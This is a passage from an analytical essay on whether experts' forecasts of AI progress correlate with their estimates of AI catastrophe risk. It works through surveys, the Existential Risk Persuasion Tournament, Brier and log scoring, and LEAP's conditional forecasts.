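Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, argues that people underrate the robustness of those methods because of misunderstandings. A low response rate does not prove bias, but it can distort a correlation, because researchers' views on both timelines and risk may affect whether they reply. If those who expect HLMI soon and fear it are especially likely to respond, the sample will show a stronger link between the two views than exists in the profession.

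A high estimate of the risk is also a poor guide to what a researcher worries about most. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A researcher can, without contradiction, think AI has a 10% chance of ending human control and spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

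The researchers also disagreed about whether AI should slow down. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% between the two surveys, as did the median risk estimate, but the respondents who favored a much slower pace need not be the ones who gave higher risk estimates.

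### A correlation among safety leaders

A February 2026 survey does report the correlation, but for a much smaller and more unusual group. It went to attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading figures in existential risk and AI safety. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

Each respondent estimated the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers chose to use it. The median year was 2033. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 25% and the average was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

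The correlation between the AGI date and the risk estimate was -0.25, so people who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates. Based on the square of that correlation, a straight line relating the two answers accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

Knowing an attendee's AGI date helps only a little in guessing their estimate of the risk. The standard deviation of the risk estimates, a measure of their typical distance from the average, was about 24 percentage points. Knowing the date would reduce the typical error of a guess only to about 23 points. On the fitted line, a person whose date is one standard deviation earlier than average gives a risk estimate about six percentage points higher.

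The sample is also too small to pin down the correlation. The organisers do not give a margin of error, but if this is an ordinary correlation calculated from all 59 people, the usual method is to convert r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a roughly normal sampling error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = -0.25 and n = 59, z is -0.255 and the error is 0.134. Going 1.96 errors either way gives -0.517 to 0.007, and converting back gives a 95% interval for r of about -0.48 to 0.01. At one end is a moderate link, at the other no link at all.

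A weak correlation is roughly what we would expect from the arguments about timing, because nearly all of these people, like Erin and Farid in the earlier example, expect AGI well before 2100. The latest 50% date anyone gave was 2045, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. An earlier or later date therefore makes little difference to whether AGI arrives this century, and can affect the risk mainly by changing how much time there is to prepare.

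McAleese guessed that a year of preparation removes about one percentage point of risk. At that rate, the five years from 2031 to 2036 would remove about five points, a difference that is hard to detect among estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. The summit's answers differed by six points per standard deviation of the dates. If that standard deviation was about four years, as the spread of the middle half suggests, the difference is about 1.5 points per year, close to McAleese's guess. But the interval around the summit figure includes zero, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

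The risk question also asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, without mentioning AI. Someone who thinks early AGI is dangerous but would also protect humanity from engineered pandemics might give the same total risk whether AGI comes early or late. The correlation with AI risk alone could therefore be stronger or weaker than -0.25.

Attendees also disagreed about what they were forecasting, so two people who expected the same future could give very different probabilities. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or no human values survived.

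The date when attendees expected AGI made a clearer difference to what they wanted to do. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with people's), while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. This need not reflect different views of the total risk, because someone who expects AGI in 2030 could agree with someone who expects it in 2040 about the risk by 2100 and still have more reason to spend those resources now.

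### How the choice of people affects the result

Critics of the summit survey objected mainly to who was invited. One said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, had pointed them to memos arguing for some of those ideas, and had then polled them. This critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views but thought many people had answered before reading the memos.

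Another critic thought that a gathering of this size was bound to include many people who weren't really leaders, and that it needed the strongest dissenters from schools of thought such as the campaign to pause AI and academic machine learning. An attendee estimated that about half of the five schools the critic listed were decently represented.

Selecting respondents who are worried about AI raises the median risk estimate, and a third commenter pointed out that it probably also affects the predicted dates for AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to work on AI safety today. Researchers who worry mainly about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

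The safety leaders expected AI sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey (2033 against 2042) and gave a higher risk of disaster (25% against 10%). This is weak evidence that early dates and high risk go together, because the two surveys were more than a year apart and defined both the AI and the disaster differently. The difference may mostly reflect who joins the field of AI safety, which recruits people who hold both views.

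Selection can also distort the correlation within the group in more than one way. If nearly everyone expects AGI in the early 2030s, the dates vary little and the correlation will be weaker than in a more varied group. If people join the field because they think AGI is near or because they think it is very dangerous, those who expect it late will mostly be people who think it very dangerous, since they would otherwise have stayed away. Late dates would then go with high risk estimates inside the field even if the two were unrelated outside it. The survey found the opposite, so the link among people in general could be stronger than -0.25.

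On the other hand, people who attend the same events and read the same memos may pick up early dates for AI progress and high estimates of catastrophic risk together. This would strengthen the correlation even if no one inferred one forecast from the other.

Kestin and Soares surveyed an extremely self-selected group, people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They used a version of the AI Impacts question that told respondents to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range before the talk and in the 60% to 80% range afterwards. The median AI researcher had said 5% in 2023.

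### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Severin Field's survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* focused more on the beliefs behind the numbers. Field used interviews with AI experts to compile nine statements about AI and its dangers, and 111 people, mostly academics, rated their agreement from 1 to 5. As with AI Impacts, the response rate was about 10%, and most of the people he approached had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

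Field found two clusters of beliefs, one that AI is a controllable tool and one that it is an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to agree that humans can always turn them off and that fears of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, people who expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tend to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

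One of the strongest correlations in the survey is between views of the danger and what Field calls "timelines", meaning people's answers, from never to as fast as possible, when asked when AGI *should* be built. Those who wanted it soon tended to be less worried. At the summit, people who *expected* AGI soon tended to be more worried. The two results are compatible, because someone can fear AGI, expect it by 2030 and still wish that nobody would build it.

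Two of the nine statements are closer to capability forecasts. The table shows average agreement with each, along with views on catastrophe. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
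| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers have the most faith in existing methods and are the least likely to think that the risks are overstated. This pattern depends entirely on the safety researchers, because academics and industry professionals have almost the same view of existing methods, and industry is slightly more dismissive of the risks. The sample also included very few safety researchers. Their nine averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the research.

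The first statement looks the most useful, and Field reports that agreement with it is highly correlated with other beliefs. But it combines a forecast with a judgement about whether to worry. Someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away might agree because 30 years is a long time, or disagree because safety research could take longer. If people who call AGI too distant to worry about also call the risks overstated, both answers may only reflect a lack of worry about AI.

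Field offers familiarity with AI safety, rather than forecast dates, as an explanation for the two clusters. Respondents who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Some 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The more familiar people were with this idea, the less they thought the risks were overstated. The correlation was -0.23, about as weak as the summit's correlation between dates and risk.

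Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them. But it is at least as plausible that people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. In a small test, Field had each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. The reading took only a few minutes, so the test doesn't rule out his explanation.

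The Harvard survey found no significant correlation between how much attendees already knew about the arguments and how high they rated the risk before the talk. Attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI killing everyone, so the sample may have lacked the kind of unconcerned people who produced the correlation in Field's sample. As with the summit, whether two beliefs go together depends partly on who is surveyed.

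### Policy analysts

Policy analysts are harder to study than AI researchers or safety specialists, because most surveys of AI experts recruit engineers or mix several professions.

LEAP deliberately includes different kinds of experts, including some policy researchers at think tanks. It surveys its members every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

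The differences between experts and other people are larger. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the main AI laboratories do.

Even if policy researchers forecast much as computer scientists do, they may not connect progress to risk in the same way. Two professions can have the same medians when the people who expect AGI early are the most worried members of one and the least worried members of the other. Similar medians can also hide wide disagreement within each profession.

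A panel's forecasts vary both because members disagree with one another and because each member is unsure. A policy researcher whose median date for AGI is 2050 may think there is some chance of it by 2030 and some chance that it never comes. Her uncertainty about the date matters a great deal to her estimate of the risk, but a correlation across people omits it because it uses only the differences between their central estimates.

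LEAP can measure the correlation, and how it changes, better than AI Impacts can because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It also asks them to estimate the risk under different rates of progress. Some answers need careful interpretation, though. For example, *Introducing LEAP* now presents the 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030 as the share of panellists expected to choose that scenario, not as the probability that it happens.

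For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries many questions about harm but none about when AI would reach any given level of capability. The experts included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method between September and November 2025. In this method, people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers.

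The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to AI that pursues the wrong goals. For each risk in which they had expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

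These numbers are far above the median LEAP expert's 0.08% (slow progress) and 1% (rapid progress) for a catastrophe by 2030. Most of the gap is probably due to different definitions of catastrophe. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. For Saeri and colleagues, one million deaths were enough, as were $100 billion in financial losses or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. They had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion during a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

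A fairer comparison is the LEAP experts' median forecast of a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The financial threshold is the same as in the Delphi study, but the deadline is 20 years later and the death threshold is far lower.

Other features of the Delphi study may have raised its estimates. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can increase. They recruited partly through a public form that let people nominate themselves, and they acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts. Participants also rated only the risks they knew about, so the figure for cyberattacks comes from people who had chosen to study that kind of risk.

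Combining the 18 probabilities would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. A single cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. If the risks were instead independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%.

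The study asked the experts to suppose that organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective measures against the risks. Under that assumption, the average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers. These forecasts are conditional on what people do about AI, not on how fast AI improves. Experts who expect slow progress could have given the same answers as experts who expect AGI by 2030, and the questions would not distinguish the two groups.

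No one appears to have published a correlation between capability and risk forecasts for policy analysts alone. Field's survey had no separate category for them, and the Delphi study included them but did not collect capability forecasts. LEAP includes policy researchers who answer both kinds of question, so the Forecasting Research Institute could calculate the correlation for them.

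## Short-run accuracy and long-run risk beliefs in a scored tournament

A survey can show that the safety leaders who expect AGI early also tend to worry more about it, but it can't show whether they forecast accurately. Testing that requires asking the same people for short-run forecasts and for their beliefs about long-run risk, then scoring the short-run forecasts once the outcomes are known.

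The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. A few months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-range questions whose answers are informative about the long run.

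### Who took part and what they predicted

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate, biology or existential risk in general. (The introduction to Hadshar's post has the two group sizes the other way round, but its own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.)

Superforecasters and experts first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type and forecast again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the next stage, in which the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate and another revision. In a fourth stage, participants could make final changes. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions due by 2030. For later dates, they paid participants for predicting what others would say, and they also gave prizes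 for persuasive written arguments.

| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Catastrophe is defined as in LEAP, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The AI experts' median forecast for 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and nearly eight times for extinction.

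Only about 30 AI experts answered, and they were not representative of people who build AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, met only a small fraction of the participants but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives AI risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The comments also report that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in arguments about the end of the world.

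### Scoring a forecast of Olympiad gold

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. It comes to 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. Lower is better on both measures, and both groups did badly. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

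Both rules reward honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), so her expected score is lowest when q equals p. Reporting a probability above or below p worsens her score on average.

The Brier and log scores treat extreme forecasts differently. A Brier score can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who had given Olympiad gold a one-in-a-million chance would have scored only slightly worse than the superforecasters. Her log penalty, which has no upper limit, would have been 13.8. The difference between two forecasters' log penalties depends on the ratio of their probabilities. The experts gave gold about 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability, so their penalty was lower by 1.3, the natural logarithm of 3.7.

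The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of reaching 2100 without being wiped out by AI. The superforecasters gave it 99.62%, only 1.03 times as much. The Olympiad result is therefore much stronger evidence about which group forecasts better than the rest of the century will probably provide. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that survival would hardly show who had been right, and that the participants were clever enough to know it.

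### Too slow on AI, too fast on hydrogen

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group had given to four of the AI results.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
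| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. An early sign came in 2023, when a leak put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had been $35 million. AI's Olympiad results, which had already surprised the forecasters, also kept improving. The AI models that won gold in 2025 all failed problem 6, typically the hardest, but according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems had perfect scores of 42 out of 42 the following July.

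With climate technology the participants made the opposite mistake. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI and further off on climate technology, because in both fields they expected more change. (They were not the same people, since the Institute compares superforecasters with experts in the field concerned.)

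Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. High scores on these questions therefore partly reflect a tendency to expect nothing dramatic, which led to poor forecasts on AI.

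### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations for AI and for the other dangers were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view of the risks by 2100.

This is the only direct test so far of the idea that someone's p(doom) deserves more weight if they are good at short-range forecasting. The correlation was near zero, which supports neither sceptics who cite the superforecasters' track record nor worried people who cite the experts' better results on AI. But a correlation near zero can arise in several ways, and only some of them would mean that forecasting skill is unrelated to views about risk.

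One way is chance. If nearly all 169 participants entered the calculation, the usual 95% margin around a correlation of zero is 1.96/√166, or about 0.15 either way. That is enough to rule out a strong link between risk estimates and *measured* accuracy. Measured accuracy is an imperfect guide to skill, however, because luck plays a large part in a set of 38 questions. The standard formula for the effect of such noise is

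observed r = true r × √(reliability of accuracy × reliability of risk estimates),

where reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects a stable difference between them. The published summary gives no reliabilities. If they were 0.25 for accuracy and 0.64 for risk estimates, the square root would be 0.4, and a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as 0.14 and vanish into the margin of error.

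The risk estimates may also be noisy. The Institute asked some members of the public for the chance of extinction in odds ("1 in 1,000") and others in percentages, and according to a comment under its announcement, the estimates given in odds were six orders of magnitude lower. An Institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, since the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody in the discussion could cite a test of it. If the format changed their estimates by even a thousandth as much, the change would still be larger than the gap between the tournament's two groups.

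A more serious problem is that the overall accuracy score mixes topics. Suppose Jonas expects every technology to change slowly and Kim expects them all to change fast. Jonas does badly on the Olympiad question and well on the hydrogen question, and Kim does the reverse. Their overall scores could be identical even if Kim's estimate of the risk from AI is ten times Jonas's. If everyone in the tournament were like one of these two, the people with the best AI forecasts would be the most worried about AI, but overall accuracy would still be uncorrelated with worry.

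An accuracy score also doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. In the next example, four people predict a test score that turns out to be 60.

| | Prediction | Error | Size of error | AI risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 40 | −20 | 20 | 2% |
| Marco | 50 | −10 | 10 | 4% |
| Nadia | 70 | +10 | 10 | 6% |
| Oskar | 80 | +20 | 20 | 8% |

In this group, the risk estimate has a correlation of 0.99 with the signed forecast error, but zero with the size of the error. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would therefore wrongly conclude that forecasts of AI progress were unrelated to worry.

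Scoring the AI questions separately would deal with the first of these difficulties, and keeping the sign would deal with the second. But there are few AI questions, and their outcomes are not independent. If they were, the four results in the earlier table would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios. All four results reflect a single surprise, which is that language models improved much faster than people in 2022 expected. We can tell from them who expected that improvement, but hardly who would also have foreseen a slowdown, and someone with real skill at forecasting AI should be able to do both.

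More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. The Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

### Should people who underrated AI progress worry more?

An obvious response to the benchmark results is that the superforecasters should raise their estimates of the risk. They expected AI to improve slowly, and it didn't. The risk by 2100 depends partly on what AI can do by then, so if they based their low estimates on slow progress, those estimates rest on a mistake.

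Scott Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he read the results, considered this argument in 2023 and was not convinced. He noted that most participants already thought AGI would probably arrive by 2100, and that they disagreed mainly about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. He estimated by eye that the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 80%. If that is right, and if only AGI could cause the catastrophe, then certainty that AGI will arrive would raise their 2.13% only to about 2.7%.

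Earlier arrival also leaves less time for safety research, as McAleese argues. Alexander accepted this but doubted that people who put the risk of extinction at 0.4% were thinking in those terms. When the Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

Alexander's reply depends heavily on which kind of AI is assumed to be dangerous. The tournament let Bostrom decide what counts as AGI. A survey after the tournament also asked about transformative AI, defined as AI in a world whose economy grows by more than 15% in a single year. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster gave this only a 3.75% chance by 2070. Someone who thinks that only AI this powerful could kill a tenth of humanity therefore has a lot of room to raise her estimate of that risk. If the benchmark results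 persuaded her to triple the 3.75%, her estimate of the risk by 2070 would triple as well.

McCluskey's account suggests that participants disagreed about how powerful future AI would be. Many of the superforecasters he debated suspected that recent advances were the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

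But the groups may not have been divided over test scores. The tournament report, which Alexander quotes, found that their forecasts of performance on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030 differed little or not at all, though the experts did give higher probabilities to the scores that AI had reached by mid-2025. A comment on the Institute's announcement quotes a similar finding, that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators. These findings suggest that near-term forecasts and long-run worry were only loosely connected across participants, but they are not evidence about forecasting skill.

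A sceptic could therefore say that she never took these tests as a measure of the danger, and that a surprisingly high score may come from training aimed at a narrow task and need not mean that powerful AI is any closer. Whether she should revise her estimate of the risk depends on the reasons she gave in 2022. The results defeat the argument that AI couldn't do mathematics, but they barely weaken the argument that even a superhuman mathematician would have no means of killing everybody.

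Alexander gives a rough idea of how much those who should revise their estimates might raise them. Between the summer of 2022 and mid-2023, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus raised their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. If the tournament's superforecasters had raised theirs in the same proportion, their 2.13% would have become about 5%, still less than half the AI experts' 12%.

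Another, weaker version of the argument is that outsiders should defer to the AI experts on risk because the experts forecast progress better. This assumes that the two kinds of forecast draw on the same skill, but the accuracy study looked for a shared skill and did not find one. The experts' advantage also came in a period when AI progressed quickly, so it may show only that they expected more change.

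### Worry about AI and worry about other dangers

The Institute found that participants' estimates of the risks from AI, biological threats and the use of nuclear weapons were strongly and positively correlated.

Differences in people's general outlook on danger seem to explain most of this overlap in their worries better than differences in their views about AI progress. Expecting machines to match human professionals soon is not much of a reason to expect a nuclear war. AI might help someone design a pathogen or destabilise a nuclear standoff, which would account for some of the overlap.

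The medians for extinction fit that explanation. The Institute says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but it measures the gap in percentage points. A commenter on the announcement gives the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 as 0.55%, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio is 7.9. Each group of experts was thus more pessimistic about its own subject than the superforecasters by nearly the same factor, although the arguments about the two dangers have little in common.

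Several things could produce such a general outlook. Some people may doubt that governments can handle any emergency. Others may write 1% where someone else would write 0.01%, though both mean that something is very unlikely. Another commenter suggests that people who are open to strange ideas may accept arguments for extinction risk more readily, and that anxious people may start by assuming the world is dangerous. The commenter proposed giving participants a personality test.

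A general outlook matters for any correlation between forecasts of AI progress and forecasts of AI risk. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.3, and that a person's general level of worry has a correlation of 0.4 with expecting fast progress and 0.6 with estimates of AI risk. The correlation that remains among people with the same level of general worry is

(0.3 − 0.4 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.6²)),

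or about 0.08. Most of the apparent link would have come from a third thing. The safety leaders' correlation of −0.25 between AGI dates and risk has had no such adjustment, and the organisers of that survey asked about extinction from any cause, so general pessimism could easily have contributed to it.

A general outlook may also have affected the accuracy study. Someone who thinks every kind of disaster is likely would have lost points for each nuclear or biological event that didn't happen, but regained some on the Olympiad and MATH questions if she also expected fast AI progress. The near-zero correlation could therefore be the result of two opposite effects cancelling out. Separate results for each topic would show whether they did.

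### Scored forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Since the tournament, forecasters have overestimated AI progress in some cases and underestimated it in others. The largest group with published scores is the 421 people who forecast developments through the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

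| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

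The forecasters were almost exactly right about two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Their error on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to flaws in the test than to poor forecasting. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI later examined 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

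The worst miss was on revenue, which was nearly double the forecast. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On RE-Bench, 87% of these ranges contained it, so people had been slightly too cautious, but on revenue only 58% of them did.

A few of the survey's questions were closer to risk. They asked whether OpenAI's ratings of its own models' potential to cause severe harm would rise during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of about 0.26 is no better than saying 50% every time. Many respondents had not expected AI to give people with little training meaningful help in creating chemical, biological, radiological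 or nuclear threats. Three related ratings by one company are a small test, but this worried group did not overestimate the dangers on these questions.

Epoch AI also tested whether respondents' dates for HLMI were related to their accuracy. Those who expected it by 2030 made bolder predictions about the benchmarks than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Expecting HLMI later need not make someone's benchmark forecasts worse, partly because some people expect scores to rise quickly but consider them weak evidence of real usefulness. Nearly all respondents were worried about AI, so the survey can't show whether unworried people would have been more or less accurate.

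LEAP's experts more clearly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the round closed, nearly five years early. The miss was smaller than the percentages suggest, because the section had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' 14% amounts to two. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

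The AI Futures Project, the group whose judgements Gan used, predicted faster AI progress for 2025 than occurred. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in the first year had run at roughly 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, a year of predicted developments would take about 18 months.

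The 65% averages quite different errors. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders notes that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the prediction. The scenario overstated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, which was a mistake about the starting point rather than the pace. The AI Futures Project explains that this happened because a METR study that found AI slowing programmers down had not yet appeared.

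A scenario is also not quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He adds that they were balancing plausibility against detail, since a story with many specific events is less likely to come true than a vague one. Grading the scenario shows whether the world is moving faster or slower than it described, but doesn't produce a Brier score, because the scenario gives events and dates without probabilities.

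A forecast stated as a probability can be scored however wrong it was. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million award) in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36 and his log penalty is 0.92. The superforecasters scored far worse on Olympiad gold, at 0.95 and 3.8, because they had been nearly certain of the wrong outcome.

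## Risk forecasts made conditional on AI progress

Comparing different people's forecasts can hide a link between AI progress and risk that they all believe in, as in the first worked example. A more direct test is to ask one person to estimate the risk twice, first assuming slow progress and then fast progress. The person's general pessimism and way of handling small probabilities affect both answers, so the difference between them mostly reflects how much that person thinks the pace of AI matters.

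LEAP asked its panel for such forecasts in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

### What counts as slow or rapid

LEAP uses three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes them in detail, and the table gives some of the examples.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
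| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Quick but incremental advances in automated labs | Years of work done in months or days |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept | A novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any American home at human speed | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

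An ability counts once some AI system has it, is about as reliable as a human professional, and costs no more than the professional's salary for the same time. The system does not have to be in use. If governments banned robot plumbers in 2029, for example, the world could still be in the rapid scenario.

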